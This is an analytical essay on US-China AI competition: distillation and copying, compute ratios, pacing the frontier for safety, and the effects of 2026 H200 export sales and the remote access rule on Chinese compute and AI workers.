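A country that is behind can copy the leader, and sometimes it only needs to know that something works. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it published a graph showing how performance improved as the model used more computing to answer. According to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. Ideas also travel from the follower to the leader, since Caixin Global credits China with 41 per cent of top AI papers.

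Distillation, or training on a rival's outputs, can save much of the work of preparing data. Anthropic cites a former ByteDance researcher who said Chinese laboratories use it to avoid that work. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* finds that the leading Chinese companies have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about autumn 2025, despite having less compute. Distillation is one possible cause, but the companies may also have tuned their models for popular tests or been lucky.

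This route is becoming harder to use. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported in November 2026 that the US government and American AI companies were both restricting the methods Chinese developers had relied on. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. The Business Times reported that the time between Moonshot's major releases might double to 12 months. If it did, Moonshot's newest model would be six months old on average instead of three, and a typical lag of six months would become nine. The effect would be smaller for the country as a whole, because several Chinese companies release models at different times.

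Stealing a finished model would close the gap immediately, but only until the victim released a better one, and the thief would still need chips to run the stolen model. Forethought considers spying and hacking hard to stop. The public evidence of distillation is much stronger than the evidence that anyone has stolen a leading model.

Researchers who change employers take knowledge that papers leave out, such as which promising ideas failed, and this can help either side. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, the best researchers keep moving to where the most advanced models are, which would widen the American lead. Anthropic also says Chinese laboratories already have world-class staff, so they may have less to gain from hiring than from getting more chips.

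These kinds of copying don't give China more chips. Domestic chipmaking would, but China is short of high-bandwidth memory and, as Anthropic notes, can't get the extreme ultraviolet machines that manufacturers use to print the finest circuits. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei added that the controls also cover repairs to chipmaking equipment. He said the software for Chinese chips is weaker too, though he thought the software mattered less than the hardware. China is therefore much better placed to close the gap in models than the gap in the number of AI workers.

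Copying and independent progress can also balance out. Suppose that

yearly change in ln(ratio) = *d* − *c* × ln(ratio),

where the ratio compares how good the two countries' methods are, *d* is how much faster the leader would improve if nobody copied, and *c* is how quickly copying closes the gap. Copying has a bigger effect when there is more to copy, so the ratio settles where ln(ratio) = *d* ÷ *c*.

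For example, if the leader's methods improve threefold a year, the follower's would improve twofold without copying, and *c* is 0.5, the ratio settles at about 2.25 to 1, a lag of nine months. Halving the rate of copying raises the ratio to about 5 to 1 and doubles the lag to 18 months. The model is much simplified, but it shows how a lag could stay in the same range for years, as China's has since 2023, and why a crackdown on distillation could lengthen the lag without making it grow indefinitely.

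### Whether one country could outgrow the world

If the ratio did keep growing, one country could end up with nearly the whole world economy. Forethought examines how this might happen after AGI, which here means AI that can do people's mental and physical work. Today, an economy doesn't grow faster just because it is bigger. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, and that ratio stays the same if both grow by the same percentage. With AGI, an economy could turn output into more AI workers, which would produce more output, so growth could keep accelerating.

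Forethought illustrates this with the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is the economy's size at the start and *k* is a constant. Each economy's growth rate is *k* times its current size, so the bigger one grows faster. Suppose A starts at 60 and grows by 3 per cent a year, and B starts at 40 and grows by 2 per cent. After 20 years A has reached 150 and B 67. After 30 years they are at 600 and 100, and after 33 years at 6,000 and 118, which gives A 98 per cent of the total. A few months later the equation makes A's economy infinite, so it can be right only for a while.

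Forethought considers several objections. One is that countries trade, so the size of the trading bloc matters. The United States has about a quarter of world output, and all the other countries would outgrow it if they traded with each other. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with allies. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 per cent. A quarter share cannot itself grow eightfold, so this works only if the rise applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3. The United States and its allies together already have over half of world output.

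No country makes everything it needs, so a sudden stop in trade could cut a country's output, to a third in Forethought's example. If its economy doubled every year, it could soon make up the loss. Another worry is that after 51 per cent of the world had outgrown the other 49, part of the winning group might outgrow its partners. Forethought considers this less serious because a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and a government could stop its own country from splitting.

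Forethought's most convincing objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest of the world is that its technology would spread. American AI would be most valuable when combined with factories, materials and workers, and most of those are abroad. An American AI system might tell German workers how to use German machines to build better robots, and the robots would then be in Germany. American AI companies would compete for such business, so Washington would have to forbid profitable sales to stop the technology from spreading. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent that spread. It thinks the most likely version is a coalition of the United States and its allies that extends the present chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

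This gives the controls some support, but only under demanding conditions. The argument starts from AI that can do physical work, which most of today's AI workers can't. Until they can, growth depends heavily on factories and robots, and China has more of both. The argument also depends on a country's share of world output, and a six-to-one lead in compute doesn't give a country more than half of that. Chip controls alone leave China free to trade with most of the world. Forethought also says that China might be the one to pull ahead, especially if the most advanced AI requires a huge industrial build-up.

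### When the lead has to matter

Amodei conceded that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, or between about 2035 and 2040. That is well after the period up to 2030 that he considered critical. Anthropic's *2028* likewise expects AI to have transformed the economy by 2028. If these timelines are right, the chips China can make in 2038 will hardly matter. If such AI doesn't arrive until 2038, China may by then have enough good chips of its own, and the controls may have encouraged it to build them sooner.

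Supporters of the controls don't have to be certain of the early date. Suppose the controls halve China's compute if the critical period comes by 2030, but raise it by a quarter if the period comes later, because China's chip industry has grown faster. If proportional changes in compute matter equally at both times, the controls help on balance whenever the chance of an early date is above

ln 1.25 ÷ (ln 2 + ln 1.25) ≈ 24 per cent.

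If the controls would instead double China's later compute, the chance of the early date has to be above 50 per cent to justify them. These numbers are invented and don't settle the question, but they show that someone can doubt Amodei's dates and still support the controls, as long as the controls would add little to China's later compute. Jensen Huang's argument holds only if they would add a lot or the early date is very unlikely.

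The recent acceleration in AI research makes an early date more plausible. But Forethought notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up economic growth very much. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Chinese government doesn't really believe in superintelligence either, which would explain why it can plan around staying a year or two behind for a decade.

### Spending a lead on safety

A country can also choose to use up part of its lead, as in Amodei's example of spending six months of a two-year lead on safety. He told ChinaTalk that a country can stay ahead either by going faster or by holding its rival back, and that going faster leaves less time to be careful.

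The law Amodei proposed in November 2026 includes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, adds that Anthropic is delaying the start of its next model's pretraining, the first large stage of training, by at least six weeks.

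Lifland (2026) estimated how long these measures would delay AI milestones in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement to a model, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These estimates are the middle values of very wide ranges.

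If Chinese companies kept their present pace, a delay of three and a half to five months would use up most of a six-month lead. But an American slowdown would probably slow China too. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal, and *America First* expects a similar effect on open models outside the United States. The remaining lead is then

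lead − delay × (1 − share of the delay that passes to the rival).

If the United States leads by six months and delays by four, and half of that delay also slows China, the American lead shrinks to four months. In September, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. By this formula, that is true only if China is delayed by the full four months, either by the pacing alone or with the help of something else, such as tighter controls.

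Some critics think the proposed delays are far too short to matter much. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines six more generations of Claude before AI reaches a critical level. A 14-day delay for each would add 12 weeks in total. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so it would probably require an agreement with China. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic has said that a meaningful slowdown would need leading laboratories in several countries to agree.

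Amodei replies that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and can slow China in other ways. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees and lists Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security as the three bills Amodei supports to slow China. A six-month lead is long enough for a 14-day wait, and perhaps a 60-day one, but not for the extra year or two that Amodei thought could greatly reduce the danger, unless China slows down as well.

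## Two export decisions worked through

In 2026 the US government made two large decisions about Chinese access to American AI chips, and they pointed in opposite directions. In January it opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200, and in November it restricted the renting of chips to Chinese companies abroad. Each decision changes China's compute first, then the number and quality of its AI workers. What that is worth depends on other inputs, on use and on how long the change lasts. The evidence gets thinner further down the list:

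| Step | H200 sales | Remote access rule |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Data on revenue, with an assumed price per chip | Rough estimates of rented and smuggled chips |
| AI workers | Rough estimate from one company in 2025 | The same |
| Quality | Data on the chips, judgement about the models | Judgement, with some press reports |
| Scarce inputs | Judgement | Judgement |
| Use | Judgement | Some data, since companies pay rent for the chips |
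| Durability | Shipments stopped in November | Scenarios |

### What unrestricted H200 sales could have done

Just before the administration approved the sales, Khan, Burga and colleagues (2025) estimated how much AI compute the United States and China would each get from the chips made in 2026. Their Institute for Progress study, *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, estimates that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much as China.

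The range comes from number formats. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which the H200, from the generation before, can't. A B300 does three times as many operations a second with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones. Khan and colleagues assume that about 70 per cent of American production could use the 4-bit format, which multiplies the American total by 0.3 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.4 and raises the figure from 21 to about 50. AI companies were not yet training models with 4-bit numbers at scale, so 21 was the better figure at the time.

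If the United States sold H200s without limit, its lead would fall to single digits, but the study's figures conflict. The summary gives a range of 1.2 to 6.7 times. The main text gives both 1.3 to 4.0 times and 2.1 to 6.7 times for American companies using 4-bit arithmetic. The sentence with the first range is almost certainly missing a "not". If so, the lead would be 1.3 to 4.0 times at 8 bits and 2.1 to 6.7 times at 4 bits, and the summary merges the two ranges, though this doesn't explain the 1.2. The PDF and the web version have the same discrepancies.

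These ratios cover only one year's production. Suppose that Chinese companies could use 2.8 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that 2026 added 30 million. If everyone outside China got 21 times as much of the new compute as China did, their lead in installed compute would rise to about 11 to 1. With unrestricted sales and 8-bit arithmetic, the lead would be between 2 and 5 to 1. The difference between the two outcomes is still large, but much smaller than the difference between 21 and 1.3 for one year's production.

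H200s are also better for running AI workers than these ratios suggest. According to the study's specifications, an H200 has 44 per cent of a B300's 8-bit speed but 60 per cent of its memory bandwidth, which usually matters more for producing tokens. Khan and colleagues found that the two chips perform about equally per dollar on many inference jobs. The H200 does worse when a very large model has to answer quickly, because Nvidia links 72 Blackwells in one fast network but only eight H200s. Industry experts told the researchers that such work could cost 2.5 to 5 times as much on H200s.

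### How many H200s arrived

In mid-July Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, said that deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips to China had begun in very limited numbers, according to Caixin's *英伟达H200重返中国但收入占比不足1% 预计下财年营收增长70%* (2026). Unnamed sources in ifeng's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026) said that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 of the chips. Washington had approved up to 100,000 for each Chinese buyer. Nvidia put its H200 sales to China at under 1 per cent of that quarter's data-centre revenue of $89 billion, or less than $890 million.

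In the next quarter, Nvidia's sales to China of licensed chips from the H200's generation rose to $2.4 billion, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia then stopped shipping them.

Assuming a price of $25,000 to $40,000 per chip, $2.4 billion in revenue represents 60,000 to 96,000 H200s, and the earlier quarter could add as many as 36,000 more. A reasonable estimate for the year is therefore about 100,000, with a range of 60,000 to 130,000. Some of the revenue may have come from other products, which would lower the total.

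If each H200 is counted as one H100, 100,000 H200s add about 3.5 per cent to the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies could already use. A US lead of 5.5 to 1 would shrink to 5.3 to 1. In the mildest unrestricted scenario, on the same assumptions about world supply, China would have gained more than 4 million H100-equivalents. Khan and colleagues had expected Chinese companies to buy in volume, partly because Beijing had not yet restricted the H200. They described the risk that Washington took fairly, but their forecast for 2026 was poor.

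### What the delivered chips were worth

If Chinese companies divide the new chips between training and inference as they do their other chips, China's AI workforce also grows by about 3.5 per cent. The H200's extra memory could raise that to nearly 7 per cent for some models.

The effect on quality depends on who gets the chips. xAI's Colossus data centre had 200,000 H100s and H200s in June 2025, so a single Chinese laboratory with all 100,000 chips would have had a large training cluster. Khan and colleagues calculated that Chinese companies could match American training clusters with H200s at about 50 per cent extra cost. Batches of 10,000 would make much less difference, though they would help a company that is short of chips for experiments.

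The effect when other inputs are scarce can only be illustrated with invented numbers, as earlier. Suppose China has two units of factories and machines, one unit of human labour and a tenth of a unit of AI labour that does the same tasks as the people, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between capital and labour. Adding 3.5 per cent to the AI labour then raises output by about 0.2 per cent. Chinese companies would probably use the chips, since they have been short of compute, but ByteDance might use some to choose videos for its users rather than to add AI labour.

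The gain also shrinks over time. AI companies have used each recent generation of chips to train leading models for about four years, so the H200s will be useful for some time. But if China's other compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the H200s' share of China's compute falls to about 1.5 per cent in a year and well under 1 per cent in two. The 2026 sales had little effect, mostly because so few chips arrived.

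### What the remote access rule closes

Parekh, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes Malaysian data centres as a key source of compute for China's leading AI companies, and argues that Washington had mostly chosen to allow this. The licence requirement in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now covers data centres that provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. It applies even if a data centre takes on such customers after buying its chips.

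Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, so the threshold is about 758 H100s. Epoch AI's median rate for OpenAI in 2025 is roughly 15 AI workers per H100-equivalent used for inference. At that rate, 758 H100s could run about 11,000 AI workers.

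The threshold applies to one data centre or to a group of linked ones, meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. Training a large model needs chips that work together, so the limit should restrict training tightly, but inference is easier to split across separate sites. If a hundred unconnected data centres each rented out 700 H100s, Chinese companies would have 70,000 without crossing the threshold. That is about 7 per cent of ChinaTalk's estimate of what they rented at the end of 2025. Finding a hundred willing suppliers would be hard, and the Bureau might decide that some of the sites were linked.

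The rule has other openings. The Bureau of Industry and Security will judge applications case by case, and it exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts people see. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing future chip supplies. Chinese companies can also still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

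To reduce smuggling, the rule adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

### How many chips get through anyway

SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An eight-chip H200 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.2 million H100-equivalents if the chips were all H200s. If they were all B300s, the total would be about 1.8 million. ChinaTalk's central estimate for smuggled chips at the end of 2025 was 452,000, with a range up to 1.3 million.

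The public evidence for the higher figure comes from trade statistics. China records importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan records exporting to China. Much of that gap arises only because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it went first. The customs category also includes ordinary servers. Prices are stronger evidence, because servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, which Nanos and colleagues say only AI servers do.

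They find at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that is 220,000 chips, or between 220,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents depending on the type of chip. The public figures therefore support about a quarter of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest depends on earlier years and private sources. Outsiders can't check it because SemiAnalysis sells its data to subscribers. Even the public part is more than twice the likely number of legal H200s.

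### Rhodium's two policies

Rhodium Group compared two directions that American policy could take. In the transactional one, Washington lets Chinese companies rent compute through the big American cloud companies. In the strict one, it enforces the remote access rule, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The ratios compare the compute installed in the United States with all the compute that Chinese firms can use:

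| Policy | US lead in 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese chip production | 2030, strong Chinese chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

The strict policy doubles the 2027 gap from 6 to 12 times. For that to happen, China's usable compute would have to halve if America's stayed the same. This is plausible, because rented and smuggled chips made up 53 per cent of ChinaTalk's total for China for the end of 2025. Enforcement can't remove chips already in China, but they will soon matter less because supply is growing so fast.

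The rule on its own would have a smaller effect. Rented chips made up 37 per cent of ChinaTalk's total. If all of them were removed, and neither licences nor new smuggling replaced them, a lead of 6 to 1 would grow to about 9.5 to 1.

By 2030, Chinese chip production matters as much as American policy. The strict policy gives a lead 3.4 times as large as the transactional one if Chinese production stays weak, but only 1.7 times as large if it grows strongly. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled policy somewhere between the two.

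### The strict policy in AI workers

Converting the 2027 figures takes several assumptions. Suppose that the world's stock of AI compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and reaches 125 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, that 72 per cent of it is in the United States, and that both countries use half of theirs for inference. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for OpenAI, 7 million AI workers on 480,000 H100-equivalents, then gives the median row, and the ends of its 90 per cent interval give the others:

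| | United States | China at 6 to 1 | China at 12 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 90 million | 15 million | 7.5 million |
| AI workers, low | 38 million | 6 million | 3 million |
| AI workers, median | 660 million | 110 million | 55 million |
| AI workers, high | 28 billion | 4.7 billion | 2.3 billion |

The strict policy would therefore leave China with about 55 million fewer AI workers, with a range from 3 million to 2.3 billion. The 55 million figure is too uncertain to plan around, but the estimate that the policy would halve the number of AI workers is more reliable.

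The evidence on quality is mostly the report that Moonshot expects to release major models half as often if it loses its compute abroad. Chinese companies could adapt. *SemiAnalysis* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), a summary of the firm's analysis, suggests that they may train at home and run their models overseas. That would protect the models' quality, but it would use chips at home that could have run copies of them. Assessments of current Chinese models also differ, so it is unclear how much quality there is to lose. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study of the whole AI industry, rated them level with those of the G7 countries and their partners, while most test results put them about six months behind.

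In the invented example with factories, halving China's AI labour lowers its output by about 3 per cent if AI workers do a tenth as much as people on the same tasks, and by 14 per cent if they do as much as people. Losing access to rented chips would disrupt actual work, because companies don't usually keep renting chips they have no work for.

Whether the effect lasts depends partly on Washington. The rule is interim and open for comment until 19 January 2027, and the document that created it also cancelled a Biden-era rule less than two years old. A law would be harder to reverse. On 4 December, Nanos and colleagues described two bills, the Remote Access Security Act (RASA) and MATCH, as still on the way. RASA would bring remote access itself under export-control law. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January.

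### Do American chips replace Chinese ones?

The main objection to both restrictions is that Chinese companies will buy from Huawei whatever they can't get from Nvidia. The change in China's compute is then

American chips supplied − Chinese chips they displace.

If each H200 displaced a Huawei chip of equal performance, China would have the same amount of compute whether or not it could buy 100,000 of them.

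Khan and colleagues argue that chip exports to China displace almost no Chinese production in the short run. They expected China to make only 1 to 2 per cent as much AI compute as the United States in 2026, because it is short of processor dies and high-bandwidth memory. A manufacturer that can sell everything it makes doesn't make less when a competitor arrives. Beijing also reserves demand for domestic chips through procurement rules and import restrictions, so Huawei has customers whether or not the exports are allowed.

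Replacing rented chips would be even harder. According to testimony published by the Hudson Institute, Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. Huawei's new Ascend 950PR is less powerful than the H100, so Chinese companies would need more than a million 950PRs to replace the roughly one million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates they rent. That is over half of the 2 million chips that the Council on Foreign Relations assumed Huawei would make in 2026, and other customers already want those chips.

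The objection is stronger over a longer period, because a ban would send Huawei more of the skilled customers who can find faults in its software. Khan and colleagues reply that Beijing is already pushing such customers towards Huawei. It had DeepSeek use Huawei's chips even though DeepSeek had Nvidia chips, and this led to a failed training run. The controls may therefore add little to Beijing's push, but nobody has measured how much they add.

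Rhodium Group's scenarios can be used to test the opponents' argument under assumptions that favour it. Suppose Chinese chip production succeeds only because of strict controls, and would have stayed weak under the transactional policy. The American lead in 2030 is then 5 to 1 under both policies, while in 2027 it is 12 to 1 under the strict policy and 7 to 1 under the transactional one. On these numbers, driving China towards self-reliance doesn't leave the United States worse off in compute by 2030. It could well do so afterwards, when China would have a strong chip industry and Nvidia would have lost the Chinese market.

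### Does dependence give leverage?

The Cipher Brief describes conditional sales to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a share of the revenue, as a way to keep some leverage through controlled access. Critics answer that American companies might be financing the AI that will make them obsolete.

A seller has leverage only if it can take away something the customer would hate to lose. The H200s provide little leverage because they added only a few per cent to China's compute, and Nvidia can refuse the next shipment but can't recall chips already in China. Beijing's own import restrictions weaken the leverage further.

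Rented compute supports the dependence argument much better, because it makes up over a third of what Chinese companies use and a cloud provider can close an account in minutes. Carrying out the threat ends that leverage, however, and gives every Chinese company that loses its chips in Malaysia a new reason to buy from Huawei. Since the Bureau decides case by case under the November rule, it could instead approve rentals and threaten not to renew them, which is close to Rhodium Group's transactional policy. Smuggling would still have to stop first, because a company that can get chips elsewhere has less to fear from losing a rental. Rhodium Group treats closing those back doors as a condition for either policy.

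### Who pays for the restrictions

Nvidia hardly needs the H200 revenue, since the $2.4 billion was about 2 per cent of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue it reported for the quarter. According to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), the company expects total revenue to rise from $115.8 billion to about $130 billion in the next quarter. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) reports that this forecast includes no licensed sales of these chips to China. Losing the Chinese market for a decade would cost Nvidia far more than one quarter's sales, because China could become one of the largest buyers of AI chips.

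The remote access rule hurts other companies more. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers have delayed or cancelled since the rule. Banks have paused loans for data centres, and operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

When Nvidia stops making H200s for China, it can make more compute for other buyers. H200s use the same kind of memory as Blackwells and similar packaging, both of which have been scarce, and a wafer of Blackwells provides more compute than a wafer of H200s. The gain is small, because 100,000 chips are well under 1 per cent of a year's supply. The rented chips matter more, because other companies would have about 6 per cent more compute if they took over all that ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies were renting. American companies don't need a licence to buy chips in the five newly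 restricted countries.

Chinese retaliation is the hardest risk to estimate. Goujon and colleagues rate China as dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices, so Beijing has leverage too. Fear of its response is one reason Rhodium Group doubts that Washington will commit to the strict policy. If Chinese restrictions on materials cut American compute by a tenth in 2027, the strict policy's lead would fall from 12:1 to about 11:1. China would have to halve American compute to cancel the gain. But carmakers and weapons manufacturers also need those materials, and the compute ratio doesn't measure the damage to them.
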